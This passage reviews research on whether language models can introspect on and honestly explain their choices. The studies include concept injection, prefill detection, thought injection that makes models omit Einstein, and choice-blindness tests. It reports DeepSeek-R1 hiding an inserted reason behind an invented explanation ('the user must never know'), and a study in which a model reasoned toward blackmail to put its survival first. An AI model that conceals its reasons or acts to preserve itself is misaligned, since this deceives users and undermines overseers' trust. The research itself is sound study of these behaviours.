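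*Introspection or entropy?* argues for a simpler explanation of successful detection, in which injection makes models less certain of whatever they would normally answer. Once a model has said "yes", the injected concept is still active and supplies the name. The study injected 50 concepts into 14 open-weight models and measured the scores for "yes" and "no". Injection often raised the score for "yes" even on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" On average, the shift was no larger for the question about injected thoughts, although individual models differed widely in both directions. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also attributes yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards "yes".

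Lindsey had tested for such a shift by injecting concepts before 20 unrelated questions, and Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a change in the scores. A 4-point gain for "yes" raises its probability from 12% to 88% if it starts 2 points behind "no", but only from 0.005% to 0.25% if it starts 10 points behind.

This criticism matters for the question about intention because the model normally answers with a confident "accident", so anything that made it less certain would reduce apologies. The best defence is the control that injects a random other word. If injection only made the model less certain, it should accept "bread" just as readily when the injected concept is "silver". *Introspection or entropy?* applied a similar control to detection by asking about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one. None of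 the 14 models distinguished significantly between the two. The matching concept did make a difference in Claude's prefill test, so the criticism is weaker there.

Models may also detect something unusual without identifying it as internal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. If every altered trial is also unusual, a model can score well by detecting unusualness alone.

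Other work suggests that models have some access to their earlier states but seldom reflect it in their answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters whose internal states carried clear signs that it had detected a concept injected earlier in the conversation, even though its replies denied any injection. These signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection could work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. Training can also help, and according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives.

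### Detecting a prefilled topic

G. and Lindsey put the closest counterpart to Lindsey's question about intention to an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. They told the model that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer one of their open requests, such as the one about a food, then analyse its reply and label it "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

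G. and Lindsey transferred stored information from one conversation to another instead of adding a concept. For each token it reads, a model stores a set of numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers for the open request with those from a request to describe haggis, and left the written request and the reply unchanged.

The swap could produce errors or remove correct detections. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the haggis request could make the model report a prefill that never happened. This happened in all eight subject areas for at least one choice of when to begin the swap. G. and Lindsey also tested the reverse, prefilling text about haggis and then swapping in the request about haggis, in the five areas where short prefills reliably led to detection. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and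 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

The swap worked even when it began after the reply was complete, just as the model started its analysis. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it has to give a verdict. The reply's style can't explain the change, since every word was already fixed. Yet the model may cite style when it explains a verdict. In one ordinary trial, it justified a correct verdict by calling a phrase about a summer sky more elaborate than its usual language.

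G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped information as the model's stored intention. But that information also contained the request itself, and a request for haggis names the food. The model may have compared the reply with what it now took the question to be. An answer about pizza would then look wrong because it was off topic, whatever the model had planned. Asking the model to repeat the request after the swap would help separate these possibilities.

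The experiment gives clearer evidence about whether the verdict relies on the internal record of surprise that helps to raise entropy after an unexpected prefill. G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the swap into the part along the internal directions for surprise and entropy, and everything else. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore use one mechanism to adjust its predictions in response to foreign text and another to report that text.

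*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that a model's recognition of its own messages can also depend on an internal mark of ownership. Of the 25 open-weight models it examined, 13 had this mark, meaning that they represented their own messages differently from other text. Seven of the 13 could recognise their earlier messages, and none of the 12 models without the mark could. If recognition were unrelated to the mark, the chance of all seven being among the 13 would be about 1 in 280. Replacing a few numbers in the mark removed recognition in every model the researchers edited. So a model's report that it wrote a message, like its report that it meant a word, can change when someone alters its internal state.

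### Prefills that fit the question

More recent Claude models can sometimes detect prefills that make sense as answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began with 1,527 harmless choices, such as one between indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. They then asked the model whether any of the earlier text had been inserted.

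Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. A stronger prompt raised detection to 95% for tampered reasoning, so the lower figures are partly due to how the researchers worded the question. Warning models about prefills before they wrote anything also increased false alarms.

Models often said the text was foreign without returning to their usual answer, or returned to it without saying the text was foreign. When the insertion came at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 identified it but followed it anyway in 28% of trials. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference while claiming to have written the inserted text. Style mainly affected whether models called the text foreign, while preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. For example, having a different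 model rephrase inserted reasoning made Claude models much more likely to call it foreign, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it.

These experiments did not look inside the models, so they can't show whether Opus 4.5 consulted an earlier plan. Some of the clues were in the text. In one set of conversations, the testing software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the messages, and its answers changed substantially when Wang and colleagues removed the tags.

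## Leaving Einstein off a list and being asked why

When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, language models almost always include Albert Einstein. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got three models to leave him out and then asked them why. Because they had caused the omission, they could compare each explanation with a known cause.

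### Inserting a reason

Hao and colleagues wrote 50 prompts of the form "List the five greatest novels of the 20th century", about people, companies, works of art and consumer goods. They avoided words such as "largest", which would have given the question a factual answer. They kept a prompt only if one item appeared in at least 80% of 50 trial lists. This default item was Einstein for scientists, Coca-Cola for beverage companies and *Ulysses* for novels.

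The models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, write out their reasoning before they answer. Hao and colleagues placed a short passage in that reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They call this thought injection. It changes the text, whereas Lindsey's concept injection changes the model's internal state directly.

Each passage told the model to avoid the default item and gave a reason. Some reasons were extreme, both hateful and absurd. The extreme passage about Einstein rejected him because he was human and ended "I HATE HUMAN. NO Einstein." Other reasons were milder and plausible, such as the claim that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

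Each model answered each prompt 100 times with nothing inserted, 100 times with the extreme reason and 100 times with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 lists. The temperature was 0.4. These are the shares of lists that included the default item:

| Model | Nothing inserted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
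| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The effect persisted in longer lists. In a smaller test with ten prompts and eight-item lists, the extreme reasons cut the default item's share from 97% to 27%.

### Separating a departure from noise

A single list without Einstein might just be a rare draw. How strongly it points to the inserted reason depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an omission with the reason divided by the probability of an omission without it. For DeepSeek-R1 and the extreme reasons, this is

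$$\frac{P(\text{omitted}\mid\text{reason inserted})}{P(\text{omitted}\mid\text{nothing inserted})}=\frac{1-0.264}{1-0.997}=\frac{0.736}{0.003}\approx 245$$

An omission is about 245 times as likely with the inserted reason as without it. The ratio is about 460 for Qwen3-235B and 230 for Qwen3-8B.

To calculate the probability that a particular omission came from a run with an inserted reason, a researcher also needs to know how common such runs were. Multiplying the odds before seeing the list by the likelihood ratio of 245 gives the odds afterwards. If half the runs had an inserted reason, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 245 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If only one run in a thousand had an inserted reason, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 245 to 999, a probability of about 20%, so the omission would more likely be an ordinary rare draw.

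The likelihood ratio is large here because the default is strong. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it obeyed in every call, but it also picked another number in 22% of calls without the instruction. The ratio in that case is only 1/0.22, or about 4.5, so a single answer of 37 is weak evidence that anyone gave the instruction.

The figure of 245 is imprecise because it depends on very few ordinary omissions. An omission rate of 0.3% in 5,000 lists is only 15 lists. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 0.18% to 0.49%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 150 to 400. The published results are also inconsistent. The main results give 95% as the lowest rate for any of DeepSeek-R1's default items, but an appendix counts three prompts below 90% and reports an interval for the lowest that fits only an item that never appeared. If one of the 50 items never appeared,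 the ordinary omission rate would be at least 2% and the ratio at most about 37. Even a ratio of 37 would be strong evidence in an evenly mixed set of lists.

The inserted reason doesn't explain every difference between runs. DeepSeek-R1 kept the default item in about a quarter of its lists despite the extreme reason. This is partly because the reason worked much better on some prompts than on others. Differences between lists for the same prompt come from the tokens sampled after the inserted passage.

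### Whether the reason mattered

Each passage contained both an instruction and a reason, and the main experiment did not test either alone. The omissions might therefore show only that a model follows an instruction that appears in its own reasoning. Qwen3-235B's results fit this explanation, because it dropped the default item about equally often whether the reason was hatred of humans or a plausible concern. If it had weighed the reasons, one would presumably have persuaded it less.

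The extreme reason affected DeepSeek-R1 more than the plausible one did. This may be because the extreme passages used "must" and repeated the ban at the end, while the plausible ones used only "should". Two further conditions would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the reason. One would insert "I should avoid Einstein" with no reason, and the other would insert the claim about pseudoscientific groups with no instruction.

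The distinction affects how to judge the explanations. If the instruction alone would have removed Einstein, the hatred of humans made no difference, so a model doesn't need to mention it when explaining the omission. The explanation would still be incomplete because it leaves out the instruction.

A reason that a model states in its reasoning can also have little effect on what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail. The model sometimes reasoned, for example, that its survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. The researchers removed such statements, had the model write the rest of its reasoning again many times, and kept the runs in which the idea did not return. The distribution of final actions hardly changed. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

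Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten doubts or ethical objections usually had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Hao and colleagues' handwritten passages did have a large effect, perhaps because they contained a direct instruction and the answer mattered little. Even so, a model's response to them may not show how it treats reasons it comes up with itself.

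Researchers could use the resampling method to study Einstein's omission, starting with the rare ordinary lists that leave him out. They could restart each run from successive points in its reasoning to find where his chance of being listed fell. At an omission rate of 0.3%, collecting 100 such lists would take about 33,000 runs.

### The explanations

Hao and colleagues followed each list with a question such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. Another language model classified the replies. On a sample of 500, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time. These are the disclosure rates, with the lowest and highest rates for individual prompts:

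| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Range, extreme | Range, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% | 0–48% | 16–99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 0–29% | 1–91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 0–24% | 0–80% |

The disclosure rates cover all 30,000 runs with an inserted reason, including those in which the model had kept the default item and had no omission to explain. If every disclosure came from a run with an omission, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63% of omissions. The same correction barely changes the rates for extreme reasons, which would be at most 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19% for Qwen3-235B.

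Most of the other replies gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover several fields or to favour people who worked mainly in the 20th century. These criteria may have influenced which scientists filled the remaining places, but they don't explain why Einstein was left out. He published his theories of relativity in 1905 and 1915, so he fits the 20th-century criterion. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 cited the variety of fields on its list, but the list included the physicists Bohr, Fermi and Feynman. The models could also have applied the same criteria when nothing was inserted, and they almost always included the default item then.

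The disclosure rate also depends on how researchers ask and how they count. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge hints about a question's answer. Without special instructions, acknowledgement ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, but it was 100% for every model when researchers explicitly asked for it. A model that reports a hint on request may only be describing text in its prompt, rather than detecting any effect the hint had on its answer.

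Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The share judged to acknowledge the hint was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on the method. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the share was 97.3% under one method and 53.9% under another. The first often counted any mention of the hint as acknowledgment, whereas the second required the reasoning to treat the hint as a reason for the answer. Hao and colleagues' criterion is also strict, and they describe their rates as lower bounds.

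### Concealment or reconstruction

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal the inserted reason. Their clearest evidence is DeepSeek-R1's reasoning after one follow-up question. The reasoning attributed Einstein's omission to resentment toward humanity, included a plan to give a more respectable explanation, and added that "the user must never know". The reply gave the user the more respectable explanation.

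A second published run is less clear. The reasoning after the follow-up question described the list as "intentionally provocative" and contained attempts to justify it, but did not mention hatred of humans. Both runs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is. A count of the undisclosed cases in which the reasoning referred back to the inserted passage would be more informative.

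A model can conceal its earlier reasoning only if it still has access to it. According to DeepSeek, the service for its reasoning model drops earlier reasoning from the next turn and rejects requests that include it. The standard formatting for Qwen3 also removes reasoning from before the user's latest message, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains. Researchers who run open-weight models can override these defaults. If they don't, the model sees a list without Einstein and a question about why he is missing, but nothing about hatred of humans. Any reason it gives would be confabulation rather than concealment, because it can only reconstruct one from the list, as Shkolnikov's models did for a randomly drawn secret number.

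The disclosures suggest that the inserted passage was often visible to the models. A model would not guess from a list of scientists that its author hated humans, yet Qwen3-235B disclosed the extreme reason in 17.9% of cases, and each of the other models did so in at least 24% of cases on at least one prompt. Disclosures of plausible reasons are weaker evidence, because a model that could not see its earlier reasoning might still guess the inserted reason for leaving out Coca-Cola, which was concern about sugar. Correct guesses could therefore explain some of the difference in disclosure rates between plausible and extreme reasons.

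As a control to measure these guesses, a researcher could show each finished list to a fresh copy of the model, without the inserted passage, and ask the same question. If the fresh copy gave the same explanations as the original model, those explanations would be no evidence of access to the original reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a similar standard for models that explain human decisions. Under that standard, an explanation should be credited only if the evidence distinguishes it from one written by a system that knows the decision and invents a plausible reason.

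The model might also withhold a visible reason because of its instructions. In the published conversations, a system prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that its reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. One of the disclosures quoted in the main results also refers to a private section the user can't see, so the main runs may have used a similar prompt. Keeping that reasoning private follows the instructions, but they don't require the model to give a false reason instead. Training against hateful language could also make a model less willing to repeat the extreme reasons.

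In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues compared three positions for the passage, this time about leaving Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When the passage was in the user's message, the model explained that the user had told it to omit Lincoln. When the passage was in the system prompt or the model's own reasoning, where the user couldn't see it, the model withheld the real reason and invented historical criteria.

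### Whether the inserted reason was the model's own

Hao and colleagues wrote the passage, so a model that gives it as its own reason is partly wrong about where it came from. The most accurate reply would be that an odd instruction appeared in the reasoning and the model followed it. That reply might not count as disclosure under the strict definition, which requires the model to attribute the reason to its own decision.

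In the case studies, the model's reasoning called the omission "my own decision", but that phrase was already in the inserted passage, so it doesn't show that the model adopted the reason. In one run, the model also wrote that it felt satisfied with "this rebellion", which the experimenters had not written. This shows that it continued in the voice of the passage, as a model trained to predict text often will, but not that it had any such attitude before the insertion.

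Models like these probably don't recognise the passage as foreign unless someone asks them to look. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning they showed to four open-weight models, including a version of Qwen3-235B. They inserted an irrelevant step, deleted the second half or substituted another model's reasoning. Even when warned that the text might have been changed, the models usually did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and without a warning they did no better than chance. They spotted changes in other models' reasoning about as well as in their own, so they seem to have looked for general oddities rather than departures from their own style.

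An extreme reason should be easier to notice than a plausible one. When Napa and colleagues told the models that an irrelevant step had been inserted into their reasoning on exam questions, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. In a separate test, the models detected an inserted step that stayed on topic at a rate well below chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in the prefill tests described earlier, so these open-weight models' results may not apply to it.

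### Supplying the missing fact

Researchers can test a model's stated reason for an answer even when they don't know the real cause. If the stated reason for rejecting an option is a missing fact, they can supply the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using questions based on Wikipedia, each with a short profile of every option.

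Llama 3.1 8B was asked which film's director died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of death as 2010, and the model switched to that film. The date was false, but this didn't affect the test because the model's stated reason was only that a date was missing. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season did not change the answer.

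Rastogi also added both kinds of sentence to an option the model hadn't mentioned. If the model applied the same standard to every option, the missing fact should help there too. Each new question was a fresh prompt with greedy decoding, so the model couldn't see its earlier answer or its complaint. These are three of the comparisons:

| Comparison | Options per question | Items where only the first edit won the model over | Items where only the second did | Odds ratio | Corrected p |
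|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected option | 4 | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned option | 4 | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.243 |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 6 | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, 25/7 = 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons. Supplying the missing fact at the rejected option therefore had more effect than adding an irrelevant sentence. But in nearly 350 of about 380 items, the two edits had the same result, usually no switch to the edited option.

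Rastogi designed the experiment to make the comparison in the second row, which was not significant after correction. It was significant in a run with six options, but only because of one model. With three other models and four options, neither kind of comparison between the missing fact and an irrelevant sentence was significant.

The strongest result is in the third row. The model switched to the rejected option more often than to the unmentioned one when the same irrelevant sentence was added to it, which has nothing to do with the stated reason. The rejected option was probably the runner-up, since it started with about twice the probability of the unmentioned option, and a smaller disturbance might be enough to put it first. The evidence doesn't settle whether this explains the result. When Rastogi looked only at items where the two options started with similar probabilities, nearly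 all came from one model, and very few of its answers had changed.

The missing facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the third of items where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio at the rejected option fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An early version of the software that parsed the answers sometimes recorded a rejected option as the chosen one, which would have increased the number of significant comparisons from four to six.

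Unlike a list of great scientists, these questions have correct answers. Someone who learns a director's date of death should take it into account when asked which director died later, whatever reason they gave before. So a switch may be a sensible response to new evidence rather than a sign that the earlier complaint was sincere. This doesn't seem to explain the whole result, because the odds ratio at the rejected option was higher, at 5.33, on items where an added date could not affect the order being asked about. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the complaint was wrong because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

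The same approach could test explanations for leaving out Einstein. Suppose a researcher inserts a passage containing a reason, and the model's explanation is that the list was meant to cover a variety of fields. The researcher could then keep the passage but ask for the five greatest physicists of the 20th century, where variety of fields is no reason to exclude him. If Einstein was still missing, the stated reason would not explain his absence. The researcher would first have to measure how often he appears on the new list without the passage. A control with an irrelevant change of similar size would show whether any rewording puts him back on the list.

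### What a transcript cannot settle

Even a perfect record of what a model wrote may not show how it produced an explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Three models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, two of the three mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of explanations, and the third in 6.4%.

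There are two possible reasons the model doesn't mention the expert's opinion. It might construct its explanation from the question and answer alone, or the opinion might influence the explanation without being mentioned. The transcript would be the same in either case, so a researcher has to examine the model's internals to tell which happened.

Hao and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's internal states while it explained its lists with directions associated with sycophancy, dishonesty and "evil", and found correlations of up to 0.56, 0.41 and 0.44. They interpret these as evidence of a structured pattern behind the invented explanations. But each figure is the highest across all the default items, and the maximum for dishonesty was 0.41 with both extreme and plausible reasons, although the model disclosed the plausible ones far more often. The sycophancy correlation might also simply reflect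 flattery in the replies, since one of DeepSeek-R1's explanations began by calling the user's question excellent. A better test of concealment would compare these states with those from equally polite replies that did disclose the reason.

Eftekharizadeh requires a control of this kind for every internal measurement. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but contain no information about the cause being tested. In one experiment, he tested whether the model's explanation used the expert's opinion by copying internal states from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This changed the model's predictions by 0.194 on the chosen scale. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189, so nearly all the effect came from copying in any such state, whichever option the expert had named.

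A second experiment used a direction that tracked which option the expert had named. In the model where removing this direction had the largest effect, a direction calculated from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A random direction with a similar overall shape produced a smaller effect, so a researcher who used only that control would have accepted the result.

Under this standard, a failed control means that the explanation's use of the cause is "not established". It doesn't show that the model didn't use the cause, because the relevant information might follow a route the experiment didn't test. Another model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its internal state by different amounts. The experiment had also changed which option the expert named together with whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining.

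## Telling a model it chose the other answer

People also explain their choices with reasons that played no part in them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they cited differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

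In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is weaker for moral opinions, where people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

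*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews these experiments and adapts the swap to language models. With this method, the researcher doesn't need to know what caused the original answer, because no explanation of a choice the model never made can be a correct report. This is an advantage over inserting a reason into a model's reasoning and asking about the result.

### Swapped preferences in people

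Wu first had 50 people each read 20 pairs of AI replies and pick the better reply in each pair, a task that developers use to collect training data. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a reply about the planet Venus but then saw the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this other reply as specific and accurate.

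Most of the justifications were less striking:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the reply on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, people justified their original choice while looking at the other reply. Wu interprets this as implicit memory. Only 21% of the justifications clearly defended a choice the person had not made, so the 91% figure overstates how often people invented reasons.

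Language models sorted the justifications, and a second review moved 13 to another category, so the shares are approximate. The 18 reports came from only 11 people. Wu's confidence interval for undetected swaps, 86% to 94%, treats the 200 trials as independent, so it is somewhat too narrow.

### The same test on models

Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to each of fifteen models at temperature zero. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why. If it had chosen B, the next message calmly congratulated it on preferring A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted this false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33%.

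In a trial run, DeepSeek-V3 was falsely told 100 times that it had chosen the other answer, and it rejected the claim 99 times. In a case where it accepted the claim, it had originally chosen B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. After being told it had chosen A, it praised A as clear and focused and criticised B for a confusing tangent.

Most models did much better than the people, but they had an easier task. The people could no longer see which reply they had chosen, whereas each model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation. A model could reject the false report by comparing it with the earlier text.

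To find out what the models relied on, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the label of the chosen reply. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false reports, up from 1.5%, even though the label was enough to correct the user. If the model had remembered choosing B independently of the written reasons, removing them should have made little difference. It had probably been rereading those reasons. A paragraph about the faults of reply A conflicts with the false report more obviously than a single letter does.

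DeepSeek-R1 was not typical, though. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models rejected nearly all the false reports with or without the reasons. Their success also isn't evidence that they remembered choosing, because a model can reject a false report by rereading the label.

Wu did not examine the models' internal states, so the models may also have used information stored while they were choosing, as Claude seemed to do when Lindsey asked about prefilled words. Asking for only a label may also have changed the choice itself, because a model that doesn't have to give reasons might choose less carefully and end up with a weaker preference. A better test would let the model write its reasons and then delete them before the false report. Another would show the model a different model's choice and reasons as if they were its own. If it defended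 that choice as reliably as its own, reading the text would be enough to explain its performance.

Correcting a false report is also different from standing by a choice. In another condition, the user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across thirteen models, excluding two whose results were invalid because of a coding error.

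### Why weak preferences are easier to swap

Models were more likely to accept a false report when their original preference was weak, probably because the user's remark can reverse a small difference between two scores more easily than a large one.

However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with a human annotator's judgment in the original dataset, and did not measure these leads. Wu's participants agreed with the annotators only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the annotators' judgments are a poor guide to how close a pair was for a particular model.

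In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) directly measured how strongly a model preferred an answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions such as which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and calculated its confidence from the scores of the two options. They then asked for a final answer. The lower the model's initial confidence, the more often it changed its answer.

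### Sticking to a visible answer

The main purpose of that experiment was to test whether seeing its first answer makes a model keep it. In half the conditions, the second prompt included the model's first answer. In the other half, "xx" appeared in its place. The prompt also described advice from a second model, which was fictitious. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was hidden as well. These are the rates at which the final answer differed from the first:

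| Condition | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| The model's own answer, contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Answer attributed to another model, all advice | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it is called choice-supportive bias. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed it too.

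Part of the difference comes from sampling. The temperature was 1, so a model that couldn't see its first answer had to sample a new one. If it gives one option a probability of $p$, two independent draws differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% when $p$ is 0.7. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see it and received no advice. The first draw had become a written commitment, much like the secret number that Shkolnikov drew and added to the conversation.

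Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have reconsidered the question. But that question is very easy, and Gemma might still copy its earlier answer when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

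The last row of the table is the best evidence that ownership matters. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, seeing that answer did not make Gemma more likely to keep it. If anything, another model's answer should carry more weight because it could reflect different knowledge, while Gemma's own answer was only a sample from probabilities it could compute again.

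A similar bias may have contributed to the denials in Schwitzgebel's chats about favourite animals, although Gemma's questions, unlike Schwitzgebel's, had correct answers.

The bias towards a visible answer may seem hard to reconcile with how readily Wu's models gave in to pressure. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same model. They compared its changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner who applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers a. The correct new confidence in b is

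$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 0.63$$

a fall of 17 percentage points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice. In this example, that would take its confidence in b down to about 37%, and it would switch to a. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect. A model can therefore be too attached to its own answer and still give too much weight to someone who disagrees.

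### Ratings that drift apart without a change of mind

Psychologists have long studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which dates from 1956, people rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. The increase in the gap between the two ratings is called the spread. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Someone who chooses a hairdryer over a toaster could reduce this discomfort by deciding the toaster wasn't very good.

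In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that a spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Selinger and Tapp (2018) explain why in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*. A rating is a noisy measurement of how much someone likes an object, and the later choice gives more information about how much they like it. Sorting the objects into chosen and rejected therefore also tends to sort them by how much the person liked them all along.

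Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster and a hairdryer 5 out of 10. These ratings are slightly off. Half the people really like the toaster at 6 and the hairdryer at 4, and the other half the reverse. Everyone picks the object they truly prefer 80% of the time, and their second ratings match their true preferences:

| True ratings | Object chosen | People | Second rating of chosen object minus rejected object |
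|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster 6, hairdryer 4 | Toaster | 40 | +2 |
| Toaster 6, hairdryer 4 | Hairdryer | 10 | −2 |
| Toaster 4, hairdryer 6 | Hairdryer | 40 | +2 |
| Toaster 4, hairdryer 6 | Toaster | 10 | −2 |

In the second ratings, the chosen object scores an average of (80 × 2 − 20 × 2)/100 = 1.2 points higher than the other. The first ratings had no gap, so the spread is 1.2 points even though nobody changed their mind.

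Chen and Risen claimed to have proved that this artefact always produces a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the general claim is false but proved it for objects with equal first ratings. If $D$ is the difference between the first ratings of objects $i$ and $j$, and $\Delta$ is the spread, the expected spread is

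$$E[\Delta\mid D=0]=p_iE_iQ_i+p_jE_jQ_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a person truly prefers $i$, and $E_i$ is how much more such a person likes it. $Q_i$ is the probability that this person chooses $i$ minus the probability that they choose $j$. The other three terms are the same quantities with $i$ and $j$ swapped. In the example, each half contributes 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6. The total is positive whenever some people have a real preference and choose accordingly more often than not.

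If the first ratings are far apart, the spread can be negative. Suppose someone rates the toaster 7 and the hairdryer 3, but the true ratings are 6 and 4. The gap will usually shrink from 4 to 2 in the second ratings. If the person chooses the toaster 90% of the time, the expected spread is 0.9 × (2 − 4) + 0.1 × (−2 + 4) = −1.6.

Selinger and Tapp simulated people with fixed preferences ranking 12 objects. The expected spread was about +0.70 for two neighbouring objects in the middle of the ranking and −1.03 for the top and bottom ones. Across all 66 pairs of positions, the spreads added up to zero. So if an experimenter picks the two positions at random for each person, the expected spread is zero unless something else changes the ratings.

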